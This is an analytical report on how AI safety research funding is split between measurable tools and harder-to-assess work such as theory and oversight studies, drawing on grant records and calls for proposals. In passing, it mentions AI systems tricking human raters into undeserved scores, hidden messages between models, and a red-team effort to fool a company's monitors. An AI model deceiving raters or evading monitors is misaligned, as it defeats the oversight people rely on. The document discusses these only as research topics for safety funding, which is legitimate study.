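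Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. A commentary on the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that its best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Saturated benchmarks need replacing, so a steady flow of grants to benchmarks could simply be paying for replacements. Saturation also means that a benchmark may be useful for a much shorter time than a human study that cost the same.

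### Accountability

Funders have a reason to care about measurability even if they think agent foundations matters more than any benchmark. If nobody outside a project can tell whether it is making progress, the funder can't know when to stop funding it. The commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* who works on neglected problems accepts this, and compares the funder's problem to aligning a superintelligent AI. In both cases, people must decide whether to trust an agent they don't understand, working on a problem they don't understand.

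Funders can save money by backing projects whose failures show early. Suppose a funder backs three-year projects that cost $1 million a year, and one in four will succeed. If the funder can spot the failures after a year and stop paying, the average project costs $1.5 million, or $6 million per success. If it cannot spot them, every project costs $3 million, or $12 million per success. An unbiased funder should then prefer projects it can check early unless a success among the others is worth more than twice as much.

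More generally, if projects last T years, a review after t years identifies the failures, and a fraction p of projects succeed, the less checkable success has to be worth

T / (pT + (1 − p)t)

times as much. However rare success is, this can't exceed T/t, which is three in the example. A funder who demanded ten times the value would be overdoing it. So accountability justifies a preference for measurable work, but only up to a point.

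The calculation assumes that the review is accurate, but good work on a hard problem can look like failure after a year, as it did for Wentworth's imaginary Alice. Suppose the review leads the funder to end every failing project, but also some that would have succeeded. If the funder ends more than 60% of the projects that would have succeeded, each success costs over $12 million and the funder would do better without a review. This could be the case for some theoretical work.

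Accountability also doesn't require results that anyone could check. An experienced mathematician may be able to tell that an agent foundations project is making no progress long before it has anything to publish. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund, argues that the field needs funders who can evaluate early-stage safety researchers working outside major institutions. A funder with such people on staff could take more risks on work that is hard for outsiders to assess, because its staff could judge that work better.

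### Other explanations for an imbalance

People who accept that the money is lopsided have at least five explanations that don't involve a preference for easily checked results. Each would leave different traces:

| Proposed cause | What we would observe if it were true and legibility bias were not |
|---|---|
| Few applicants | Equally strong applications succeed equally often in every agenda. A well-advertised call for theory or human studies attracts few good ones. |
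| Few qualified reviewers | An agenda's share of grants rises after a funder hires someone who knows it well, with no change in the rules. |
| Governments' mandate to test | Government money favours evaluation. Private foundations favour neither evaluation nor interpretability. |
| Companies' own demand | Money follows what companies need. Tools for oversight and multi-agent research gain when companies need them, even if they are hard to specify. |
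| A need for salaries, not tools | Agendas with few infrastructure grants get similar support per researcher, mostly as salaries. Their researchers rarely ask for tools. |

One funder's experience gives some support to the claim that applicants are scarce. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that his team looked for opportunities it was missing and was somewhat surprised by how few "excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found. But shovel-ready projects are already specified well enough to start. If funders look for those, projects that are harder to specify will seem scarce even when plenty of people want to do them.

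Counting applications wouldn't settle the matter either, because Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research, according to Manifund. It now considers it part of its job to help create organisations it thinks are missing. An earlier recruitment notice, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, says that this takes much more staff time than handling renewals and incoming applications. The supply of projects at the largest funder therefore depends partly on where its staff look for founders. If they had searched as hard for someone to run a pool of human judges as for someone to run an evaluation group, and had found nobody, that would be good evidence of a real shortage.

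Training programmes are another possible source of evidence about the shortage of researchers. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorts projects and mentor groups from four programmes in 2026 by research theme. Such data can show which topics mentors offer, but not how many applicants would have preferred something else, and mentors choose their topics with some idea of what funders will pay for. Funding refusals several years ago could also have caused a shortage of agent-foundations applicants today.

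A lack of reviewers can't by itself explain why some agendas get more funding than others. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that the field has too few people to find and assess projects, and Favaloro likewise said that limited grantmaking capacity had held back technical grants. If the shortage affected every agenda equally, there would be fewer grants but the proportions would stay the same. The proportions would change only if funders lacked expertise that particular agendas require, such as mathematics for agent foundations or experimental psychology for oversight.

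Another possibility is that reviewers have too little time and so choose projects they can check quickly. That would still be legibility bias, even if every reviewer wanted to fund the best work, but hiring more reviewers would reduce it. If the funding split stayed the same after a funder hired plenty of specialists and gave them time to read, lack of capacity would be a poor explanation.

Government mandates could explain some of the money for evaluation. An institute that must advise ministers on what AI models can do will build tests and pay others to build them. But mandates are a weak explanation for interpretability grants from private foundations. Governments can also fund other work, as Britain does through the Alignment Project. And the mandate may reflect a preference for results that are easy to understand, since it is much easier to tell a minister that a model passed 12 of 20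 hacking tests than to explain an advance in decision theory. In that case the bias would have entered when the government set up the institute, even if the people making its grants were impartial.

Companies have their own reasons to want tools. Thinking Machines Lab, which had recently published its own open models, suggests three broad topics for its grants: making models safer to release openly, understanding how alignment fails, and measuring and forecasting risk. It also invites other ideas, but research on those three topics would help it decide what to release next.

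If commercial demand explains the imbalance, scalable oversight should also be well funded, because companies need to know when their models' work is wrong. Multi-agent environments should be too, now that companies sell teams of agents. If these areas remain short of money while companies say they need them, demand alone doesn't explain the imbalance.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the view that philanthropists were right to concentrate on tools. If companies would have paid for an interpretability library or a benchmark anyway, a philanthropist's grant mostly saves them money. A philanthropist who expected this would leave such projects to the companies and support work with no commercial buyer. One possible reply is that company tools are private or serve the company's interests, so the public still needs independent ones. That is a good argument for funding independent evaluation,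 but a weaker one for funding a general-purpose library that the companies would have been happy to share.

The claim that some agendas need salaries more than tools fits agent foundations best. A mathematician may want three years of pay and a few good colleagues, and a funder who provides them has not neglected the agenda, even if none of its infrastructure grants go to theory. The claim fits the other three agendas less well, since they need environments, participants or data as well as salaries. At best it would explain one of the four shortages, and even then someone would have to check that funders had paid those salaries.

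Several of these causes could operate together, so comparing whole agendas may never separate them. Comparing projects within one agenda would reveal more. For example, one evaluation team might propose a fixed benchmark, and another might propose spending several weeks inside a company trying to fool its monitors. Both could draw on the same researchers, reviewers and customers. If funders regularly chose the benchmark, neither a shortage of applicants for evaluation work nor a government mandate to test would explain the choice.

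Such a comparison would still have to allow for accountability. With the figures in the earlier example, a funder who could check only the benchmark would be right to choose it unless success in the other project was worth more than twice as much. A funder who turned down the other project when its success was worth five times as much would be showing legibility bias.

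## What grant records show about where the money went

Grant records can help show whether interpretability and evaluation tools get most of the money. The records leave out rejected projects, so they can't prove by themselves that funders favour these tools because their results are easy to measure.

### Open Philanthropy in 2024

In October 2024, Tom Barnes, the critic whom Nadeau answered, sorted the technical safety grants on Open Philanthropy's public list by subject. They totalled $28 million for the year so far, and about 68% of that, or $19 million, had gone to evaluations and benchmarks. Barnes projected that all other technical grants would total $10.8 million in 2024, down from $62.1 million in 2022.

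A single request for proposals accounts for most of the 68%. Open Philanthropy had asked for benchmarks that test how well AI agents handle realistic tasks, and it made the resulting grants in 2024. One decision can dominate a year's figures. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, which was 69% of its technical safety giving that year but poor evidence of a lasting preference for OpenAI. Still, Open Philanthropy chose to request benchmarks rather than, say, studies of human judges. If benchmarks are easier to request from strangers, a bias towards measurable work may operate through the choice of what to request.

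Nadeau pointed out in a correction that some grants weren't on the public list yet. Open Philanthropy put its 2024 technical safety funding at about $50 million, which leaves $22 million that Barnes couldn't have sorted. Evaluations therefore received between about 38% of the year's funding, if none of that $22 million went to them, and 82%, if all of it did.

Barnes also found that funding for other technical work fell, and this finding seems to hold up better after the correction. Even if all the missing grants went to that work, it received at most $31 million in 2024, half of what it had received in 2022.

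But the projected fall in other technical grants was $51.3 million, while evaluations were on course to receive about $23 million over the full year. Even if all the money spent on benchmarks would otherwise have gone to other technical research, more than half of the fall must have another cause, such as unlisted grants or a smaller budget.

### Coefficient Giving in 2025 and 2026

The decline reversed in 2025, when Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises fellowships on the team. That is about three times the 2024 figure. MATS doesn't break the total down by agenda, so we can't tell from it whether evaluations kept their share.

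The public database doesn't help much with this either, because it groups grants under broadly named funds. For 2025, it lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million under the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 worth $85 million under the GCR Opportunities Fund, named for global catastrophic risks. By November 1, 2026, Manifund had found 75 grants worth $240.6 million in the AI fund for that year and 13 worth $46.3 million in the GCR fund. A reader would have to open each entry to learn whether the money paid for a benchmark, a policy paper or someone's salary for a year.

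The delay that Nadeau described also persists. Manifund counted 226 grants for 2025 in an earlier version of its bulletin, from the summer of 2026. By November it counted 232, so grants from 2025 were apparently still turning up well into the following year.

For 2026 the gaps are much larger. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August alone, which is more than the two public funds listed for the first ten months of the year. Its staff have described four of the largest grants:

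| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160M | Alignment theory and rigorous experiments |
| Redwood Research | Over $70M for two years | Alignment and AI control, which tries to limit the harm a misaligned model could do |
| Epoch AI | $68M for three years | Benchmarks, data on AI progress, and the economics of AI |
| An institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10M to start | Drawing top mathematicians into AI safety |

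The grants to Redwood, Tsimerman's institute and Resolution are missing from the public database. Together they come to at least $240 million, about as much as the 75 grants in the AI fund combined, and none is mainly for benchmarks or interpretability tools. An evaluation share calculated from the listed grants alone would therefore be about twice as high as it should be. If 60% of the listed money went to evaluations, adding the three missing grants would lower the share to about 30%.

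These four grants count against the idea that the largest funder will pay only for things it can easily check. But its staff chose to advertise these four, so they aren't a fair sample of its grants.

The Resolution grant has some checkable conditions. Resolution explains in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is guaranteed, while the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. An outsider can verify both without understanding the research. Both conditions concern the organisation's growth, and neither requires a theorem or a result by a given date.

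Resolution also disputes the premise that theory is hard to check, arguing that theoretical research now has more sources of ground truth than experimental work aimed at improving a score. If AI can produce proofs and software can check them, a theory project could have milestones as definite as a software library's. That would help a funder assess mathematical results, but not whether a definition of a goal captures what matters.

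Very little of the $160 million is for infrastructure that other researchers could use. Resolution will spend most of it on its own staff and computing, but has set aside a small budget for grants to others, partly to support the shared infrastructure it depends on. The grant would therefore make theory look extremely well funded in a count of 2026 research money, but would add little to a count of funding for shared tools.

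*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient's staff had closed a call for proposals to free up time for recruiting founders. The projects they wanted to start included more outside auditors, better ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, and technology for verifying agreements on AI. Auditors are evaluation organisations, but verification technology is governance tooling, so these plans only partly support the complaint that funding favours interpretability and evaluation.

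### Interpretability money that the records miss

Most money for interpretability goes to universities and research groups, and few records separate tools from the research done with them. In January 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million over two years for work at Harvard on interpretability, controllability and safety, led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. In April 2025 it recommended $743,500 for Christopher Potts's interpretability research at Stanford, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*. Both are best counted as research grants because neither record includes a commitment to build a tool, though either team might release a widely used library.

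Grant records show even less about how organisations spend general support. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies robustness, interpretability and several other subjects, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the money would help it double its research staff to more than 30 people, start a technical governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops. Someone compiling a database with one label per grant could reasonably file the whole sum under fieldbuilding or robustness, or leave it unlabelled. The total for interpretability would then omit whatever FAR.AI spends on it.

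Adding up funders' grant lists can also count the same dollars more than once. FAR.AI's backers include Coefficient Giving and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which has received money from Coefficient. Schmidt Sciences supports FAR.AI directly and is also a donor to the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, another FAR.AI backer. Tracing the money properly would require records of each organisation's spending as well as its income.

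### A count of the whole field

A public dataset from July 2026 attempts to cover every actor in the field. It lists 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, and tags each with a year, an actor and a research direction. Its 79 entries for itemised grants total $763.6 million, of which about $96.7 million is tagged as evaluations and only $1.04 million as interpretability.

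The dataset's $1.04 million total for interpretability is clearly not a usable estimate of what the agenda received. It is meant to cover all funders over more than two decades, but the Harvard and Stanford grants alone add up to $1.74 million. Taken at face value, the dataset's figures support the complaint about evaluations, which appear well funded, but contradict the complaint about interpretability, which appears to be one of the least funded agendas in AI safety.

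The evaluations figure has the opposite problem, because most of it isn't grants in the ordinary sense:

| Source of the money | Filed under evaluations | What the sum represents |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $36.5M | A five-year government budget |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | $19.7M | A four-year government budget |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10.0M | Government money for 2024 |
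| EU AI Office | $9.8M | Government money |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10.0M | A research programme |
| AI Safety Fund | $9.2M | Two rounds of grants |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.5M | One grant |

Government bodies account for $76 million, or 79% of the total. Those sums are mostly announced budgets, which the governments may not have spent yet, and they cover more than tests. The Canadian institute, for example, also backs UK AISI's Alignment Project. Some of the non-government money may also have gone to work other than tests. Schmidt Sciences launched its $10 million programme to support foundational research and divided the money among 27 projects, according to Manifund.

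The evaluations total could vary more than tenfold depending on how government money is classified and whether it is included. The dataset puts its largest British entry, the government's £100 million AI taskforce ($125 million at the dataset's exchange rate), under fieldbuilding, although the taskforce became the AI Security Institute, where testing models is central to the work. Moving the entry to evaluations, to match how the dataset treats Canada and Australia, would raise the total to about $222 million. Leaving out all government money would cut it to about $21 million.

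The dataset also misses a lot of philanthropic money for evaluations. It has one grant of $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, while Barnes found about $19 million from the same funder in 2024 alone. Correcting the total would require removing government budgets and adding the missing grants.

More than half of the $763.6 million isn't assigned to a research agenda. Fieldbuilding accounts for $326.1 million, and another $83.6 million has no usable label, including general donations to technical safety and a grant for building more capable AI. Either category could contain money for any of the six agendas in the dispute.

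Some of the dataset's 79 entries aren't single grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $144 million, for example, is the sum of its yearly totals from 2020 to 2025. That fund recommended 88 grants in its 2025 round alone, more than the dataset's 79 entries for all funders. The dataset's total across all funders from 2024 to mid-2026 is about $335 million, less than the $409 million that Coefficient's two public funds list for 2025.

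Government money makes up about 44% of the dataset, which leaves out the fuller lists of philanthropic grants. That money includes $74 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA that isn't mainly about evaluation. Government is clearly an important funder, but no single government figure measures spending on tests.

Private donors sometimes pay for evaluation because governments need help with it. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five such grants in the first half of 2026. It argues that regulators have the authority to test frontier models but can't yet test for the right risks, compare results across models and companies, or build on earlier findings. Some of its grants are meant to address these gaps, and others to keep testing institutions from being dismantled or duplicating one another's work.

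That complicates the test suggested earlier for the effect of government mandates. Even if mandates caused the imbalance, some private foundations would still fund evaluations to help regulators carry out the required ones. A foundation's grant record can't distinguish that motive from a preference for projects with neat deliverables, though the reasons given for each grant might.

### Why paper counts don't settle it

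The same dataset compares each agenda's money with the number of papers on it. In symbols, its measure is

gap = log₂(P / rM)

where P is the number of papers, M is the money in dollars and r is the average number of papers per dollar across the field. The gap is zero for an agenda with an average number of papers for its money. A positive gap means there are more papers than the money would predict, and a negative one means there are fewer.

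Interpretability has almost 37 times as many papers as its recorded money would predict, a gap of about 5.2. Agent foundations, scalable oversight and governance all have negative gaps, meaning they have fewer papers than their recorded money would predict. On this measure, the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if interpretability were overfunded and the other three areas underfunded.

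Interpretability would need about $38 million to close the funding gap, roughly 37 times the $1.04 million recorded in the dataset. Adding a single missing grant of $10 million would cut that factor to under 4, so the apparent underfunding of interpretability may largely come from money that nobody labelled.

The paper counts, which come from searching preprint titles and abstracts for particular phrases, are just as unreliable. An earlier search for interpretability papers included the word "interpretability" on its own, which matched a lot of general machine learning work, and removing it cut the count severalfold. The narrower search still shows rapid growth, from 69 papers in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but counts that depend so much on the search phrase are a poor basis for comparing research agendas.

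Agent foundations has the reverse problem. Researchers were working on it long before the label became common in papers, so the search finds almost nothing before 2024. Some of the work appears as essays and forum posts, which the search doesn't cover, so a researcher's productive year can add nothing to P.

Paper counts also have a flaw that better searches wouldn't fix. The complaint is that some valuable research produces few visible results. Such research would have few papers relative to its funding, even if it deserved much more of both. Using paper counts to judge whether it gets enough funding would build the preference for visible results into the measurement.

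Company research also distorts the comparison. When Anthropic or Google DeepMind publishes an interpretability paper, the paper can count towards P while the company's spending isn't counted in M. Academics on university salaries also add papers without needing a safety grant. A large gap between P and M could mean that interpretability is underfunded, or that other funders are already paying for it.

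### Smaller funds with longer lists

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes each recipient's name and grant amount, so its choices are easier to inspect than those of most funders. Its money in the 2025 round came from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. About $29.4 million of the round's $34.2 million went to AI, according to an outside count, and most of the rest went to biosecurity. Each organisation was assigned up to two causes after a brief look at its website, which gave a range of $28.2 million to $30.6 million for AI.

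That shows that the fund focuses mostly on AI, but it doesn't divide the AI money by agenda. Tallinn's stated priorities, as Manifund lists them, include certification of data centres, speed limits for AI development, liability laws and hardware-level controls. Several of these are governance measures, and some would need governance tools. The list suggests that he doesn't fund only benchmarks and interpretability libraries, but it doesn't show which grants he made.

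The fund's 2026 round is larger, at $63.1 million across 115 grants, and Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. The round had three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. Freedom grants came to $31.2 million, though the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. The track names don't correspond to research agendas either, so someone would have to check each recipient to work out how much went to interpretability and evaluation tools.

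Readers of even a complete grant list can misjudge why a researcher isn't on it. In October 2026, the fund withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth, citing public statements that it considered contrary to its values. He had already received a smaller, faster grant. Anyone using the final list to count support for agent foundations would see that he was missing and might wrongly blame a preference for measurable work.

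The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum now manages, gives enough detail for a rough sorting by deliverable. Its second group of 11 grantees shared more than $5 million. Judging by their titles, the projects divide like this:

| Main deliverable | Grantees |
|---|---|
| Tests, benchmarks or measurements of AI systems | Faculty AI, FAR.AI, FutureHouse, SecureBio, University of Illinois |
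| A benchmark and a study with people | Nemesys Insights |
| A study with people | Morgan State University |
| Detection or monitoring software | Apollo Research, California Institute of Technology |
| Research on groups of AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI, University of Toronto |

Six of the 11 projects involve a test or measurement of AI systems, and none is about interpretability. The titles don't always show whether a project will produce a reusable tool. FAR.AI's project, for example, is to quantify the gap between models' safeguards and the people attacking them, which might yield a reusable test or just a paper. The announcement doesn't give the size of each grant, so those six could have received well under or well over half of the money.

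The share of evaluations is high because of what the fund asked for. Its calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents, so a researcher in agent foundations would have had little reason to apply. The list is good evidence that AI companies and their philanthropic partners wanted more tests, but we can infer little from it about how they would have judged a strong theory proposal.

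The two projects with human participants are more relevant to the dispute. Morgan State is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. Nemesys is running an uplift study, which measures how much an AI system improves what people can do. Both won grants even though, as with the imagined oversight study, nobody can know beforehand how many participants such studies need. Perhaps reviewers accept that uncertainty when a study concerns a danger they already worry about.

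But these studies examine what people can accomplish with AI, not whether people can tell when AI is wrong, which is what scalable oversight studies test. A database with a single category for human studies would group the two and make oversight look better funded than it is.

### What individual grantmakers chose

Manifund gives small budgets to people who know the field, called regrantors, and lets them spend the money as they like. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists all 146 of their grants from April 2025 to June 2026, worth about $2 million in total. With a title, date and sum for every grant, it is one of the few records that allow a reasonable separation of tools from research:

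| Recipient or project | Regrants | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | Strategy for a world with superintelligent AI |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | Online forums and an events venue |
| Acausal research and standalone world-models | $120,000 | Theory |
| A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | Public communication |
| Inspect Evals and other work on Inspect | $70,000 | Shared evaluation software |
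| TransformerLens, SAELens and related projects | $25,000 | Shared interpretability software |

The acausal research in the table is about how agents might coordinate by reasoning about one another, without communicating. SAELens is a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders. Inspect Evals is a collection of AI tests that run on the British government's evaluation harness.

The software in the last two rows received about $95,000, or 5% of the money, which was less than the film got. Counting less clear cases, such as a small grant for tools to study whether models' written reasoning is faithful, would raise the share a little. Counting research that uses tools would raise it much more. For instance, one project on models' cyberattack abilities received $41,000, but the list doesn't show whether it will produce anything other teams can use.

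Neel Nanda's grants are a useful test of the theory that funders favour what they can easily measure, because Nanda created TransformerLens and knows interpretability tools well. He gave $13,000 to TransformerLens, $7,000 to SAELens and related projects, and $200,000 to Forethought. He had asked Forethought to apply because he valued its high-level strategic thinking about what people should do, and the results of that work are among the hardest in AI safety to measure.

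Another regrantor, Joel Becker, gave $72,000 to AI Digest, which makes interactive demonstrations of AI, including a "village" of AI agents. Becker wanted ways to evaluate AI systems outside the usual benchmarks, whose tasks are self-contained and easy for a computer to score. Someone sorting grants by category would count this one as evaluation, even though Becker made it out of dissatisfaction with the kind of evaluation that is easiest to measure.

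These grantmakers show little sign of favouring work because its results are easy to measure. But they are unusual in that they understand the work, risk small sums and don't need a committee's agreement. Two donors to Lightcone said that it has trouble getting money from the usual sources, which suggests that regrantors may deliberately look for projects that larger funders have passed over. If they do, a low share for tools in their grants might mean that tools were getting enough money elsewhere.

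The whole programme is also small, at $2 million over 15 months, or about half of one percent of the total that Coefficient's public funds list for 2025. Even if every regrantor were unbiased, they couldn't do much to offset a strong bias at the largest funder.

Records for some other funders are even less complete. *Trace*, Manifund's database of AI safety grants assembled from public sources, puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving since 2023 at about $47 million. Only 9% of that is itemised, and most of the rest is a lump estimate, according to Manifund's bulletin. Lightcone Commons, a newer funding scheme, expected to grant about $45 million in its first round but had published no list of grantees by November 1, 2026.

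### Venture money

Some of the money for tools comes from investors. The July dataset lists these investments separately from its grants, and they total $268.5 million across five companies. Goodfire, which develops interpretability methods, raised $50 million in its Series A round, about 48 times the dataset's total grants for interpretability. The other four companies mainly sell ways to secure or test AI systems: Protect AI raised $108.5 million, HiddenLayer $50 million, Gray Swan $40 million and Lakera $20 million.

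If the comparison with papers included Goodfire's money, interpretability would have about 20% fewer papers than its funding predicts, instead of 37 times as many. One investment can reverse the result, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

Goodfire's investors don't have to weigh its tools against a workshop on agent foundations, because the workshop has nothing to sell, so these investments shouldn't count as philanthropic bias. The investors may well prefer products whose performance a customer can check. That preference could affect the field much as legibility bias does, but a foundation that wanted to correct the effect would spend less of its own money on such products.

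A company's tools also aren't necessarily shared infrastructure, since some may be available only to paying customers. The amount invested doesn't show how much went into software that an academic or a small nonprofit can use.

Grants and investments are becoming harder to tell apart. Coefficient Giving now invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it donates its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. According to the foundation, Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. An AI safety investment could therefore appear in public records as a donation to a malaria charity.

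### Spending inside AI companies

The largest omission from grant records is what AI companies spend on their own safety research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists teams for interpretability, safety oversight, robustness and several other subjects at OpenAI alone. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says it invests heavily in safety research, but the sum it announces is a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project. A grant database can record that grant, but not the salaries and computing of OpenAI's own teams.

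Even if those teams are small, they could spend far more than the grants. As an example with invented numbers, a company with 20 interpretability researchers, each costing $1 million a year including computing, would spend $20 million a year. That is about 19 times the July dataset's total for interpretability grants over its whole period. Much of the resulting software might stay private, though companies can also give away expensive research tools, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope.

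Including company spending would probably raise the totals for both interpretability and scalable oversight, since companies have to find out whether their models' work is right. It would raise the total for agent foundations much less, because few of its questions bear on companies' next products. A philanthropist who looks only at grants might therefore give more to an agenda that companies already fund generously, and overlook one that companies neglect because its share of grants looks decent.

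## Whether selection rules and reviewers favour measurable deliverables

Grant records leave out the projects that funders turned down. Published calls for proposals partly fill that gap, because funders use them to tell applicants which topics they prefer and what a good application contains.

### The wording of the calls

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend roughly $40 million on them over five months. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas. Stars mark the eight that its staff were especially eager to fund, and daggers mark three for which they would set a high bar. Sorted by what a successful project would mainly produce, the areas look like this:

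| Main product | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark or evaluation | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Experiments on trained models, or methods for testing and changing them | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| A new kind of model to study | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Theory, concepts or a new agenda | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Some of these placings are debatable. A new agenda for aligning superintelligence, for instance, could turn out to be mostly experimental.

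Only one of the 21 areas, interpretability benchmarks, has a shared benchmark as its stated goal, and it has no star. None has a software library or a dataset as its goal. The list therefore does not seem to favour easily specified tools. Open Philanthropy's clearest preference was for experiments on language models, which all eight starred areas involve. Theory was less favoured: two of its three areas have daggers, compared with one of the other 18.

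No area is devoted to agent foundations, multi-agent environments or studies of human judges, though a few are related. One starred area includes hidden meanings in messages between models. An unstarred area concerns AIs that trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores, which a team could study with real raters. The staff also wanted more stress tests of oversight methods such as debate.

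The count understates Open Philanthropy's interest in evaluation and governance, because each had a separate funding call. A team with a new test of what models can do, for example, could apply to the capability evaluations call.

Open Philanthropy said the areas on its list were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and weren't meant to be the most important ones. That reason is unrelated to measurement and fits the explanation that funders lack qualified reviewers for some agendas. According to MATS, writing one section of a future call usually requires a long literature review and opinions from many outside experts, so adding a topic that nobody on the staff knows is a lot of work.

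The staff did see a need for theory. They doubted that existing safety techniques would keep working on systems far more capable than people, and thought that better ones would probably require fundamental research. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), an earlier version of the same page, acknowledges in a footnote that such research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques. Yet grants for a single project would typically cover six months to two years. A theorist might have done better to seek other support on offer, such as start-up money for a new academic lab, which doesn't depend on finishing one project by a set date.

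Funders can also choose a neglected subject and still favour measurable projects within it. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and four partners invited proposals on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight considerations for judging proposals, including scientific rigour, whether commercial interests would leave the problem unsolved, and whether the milestones and deliverables are "ambitious yet well-defined" and achievable in the time proposed.

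Two applicants could propose different projects that both fit the subject. One would put 100 trading agents in a simulated market and measure how often they fix prices under four sets of rules. The other would try to define what it means for a group of agents to have a goal that none of its members has. The market team can write its milestones quickly, while the other applicant would have to promise a definition without knowing whether a good one exists.

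How much that hurts the second applicant depends on the weight reviewers give to well-defined milestones. The funders don't specify any weights and say they will judge proposals holistically. They also have a lower tier of up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and pilot studies, so a team could seek funding to explore the question before committing to an answer.

The payment schedule may matter more than the entry criteria. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, pays for multi-year projects one year at a time, and each later payment depends partly on progress towards the goals in the original proposal. A team that discovers partway through that it asked the wrong question must persuade the funder that dropping those goals counts as progress. Schmidt Sciences makes an exception where a university needs several years of funding up front to hire a postdoctoral researcher.

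Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, another 2026 call, favours measurable work more explicitly. It asks applicants to find narrow bottlenecks and propose something that can be "built, tested, or measured", and it gives priority to concrete milestones within one to three years. The institute says it is concerned that very capable AI may arrive soon. If that is right, slow research loses value, and a preference for fast results isn't bias. But research can be fast without being measurable. A three-month workshop on what goals are, for example, might produce nothing that anyone could test.

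Foresight also counts high-risk, high-reward potential in an applicant's favour. It typically gives $30,000 to $100,000, with smaller sums for two areas that include AI insurance and open governance. Applicants in those areas therefore get less money to build governance tools, whatever reviewers think of their milestones.

### What the form of support selects

Funders also select projects through the kind of help they offer. The credits that Thinking Machines Lab began offering in August 2026 are worth only as much as the computing a project would otherwise have to buy. Among three projects that each cost $100,000, one that spends $60,000 on training models could cover half its total cost with a $50,000 credit. A study that spends $3,000 on an AI assistant and the rest on human judges would save at most $3,000, and a theory project that pays only a salary would save nothing.

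The lab can produce this result without turning down any theorists, so a list of its rejected applications wouldn't reveal it. It would welcome some theoretical work, such as proofs that some safeguards can't survive later training. But most of its other suggestions are for experiments that need the credits, such as training a model in defensive cybersecurity skills and measuring how much attackers gain as well.

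The speed of funding decisions can have a similar effect. Open Philanthropy expected to decide faster on some grants for research expenses, such as model access and cloud computing. In this case the oversight team could have benefited too, because the same category included payments to companies that generate human data.

Small grants suit projects that somebody has already specified. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a $1 million round in 2026 with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. TransformerLens needed $13,000 for two months of repairs, which fits within that range. The imagined oversight study would need at least $71,000 for participants alone, so its team could apply only for a pilot.

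A reviewer who has to decide on many small grants quickly can check a finished specification in minutes. The round also accepts "exploratory work justified by prior accomplishments", so a good record can make up for the lack of a detailed plan. This helps established researchers with vague questions, but not newcomers. One of the reviewers, Gavin Leech of Arb Research, asked for evaluations, but also for critiques and "weird maybe-cool ideas".

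### How reviewers treat new ideas

Even with neutral rules, reviewers might mark down unfamiliar work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) by redesigning a real grant competition at an American medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. The organisers recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty and randomly assigned each 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

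To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with terms from the standard index of medical research. A proposal with 12 terms, about the average, contains 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of terms. A proposal counted as more novel if a larger share of its pairs had never appeared together in a published paper.

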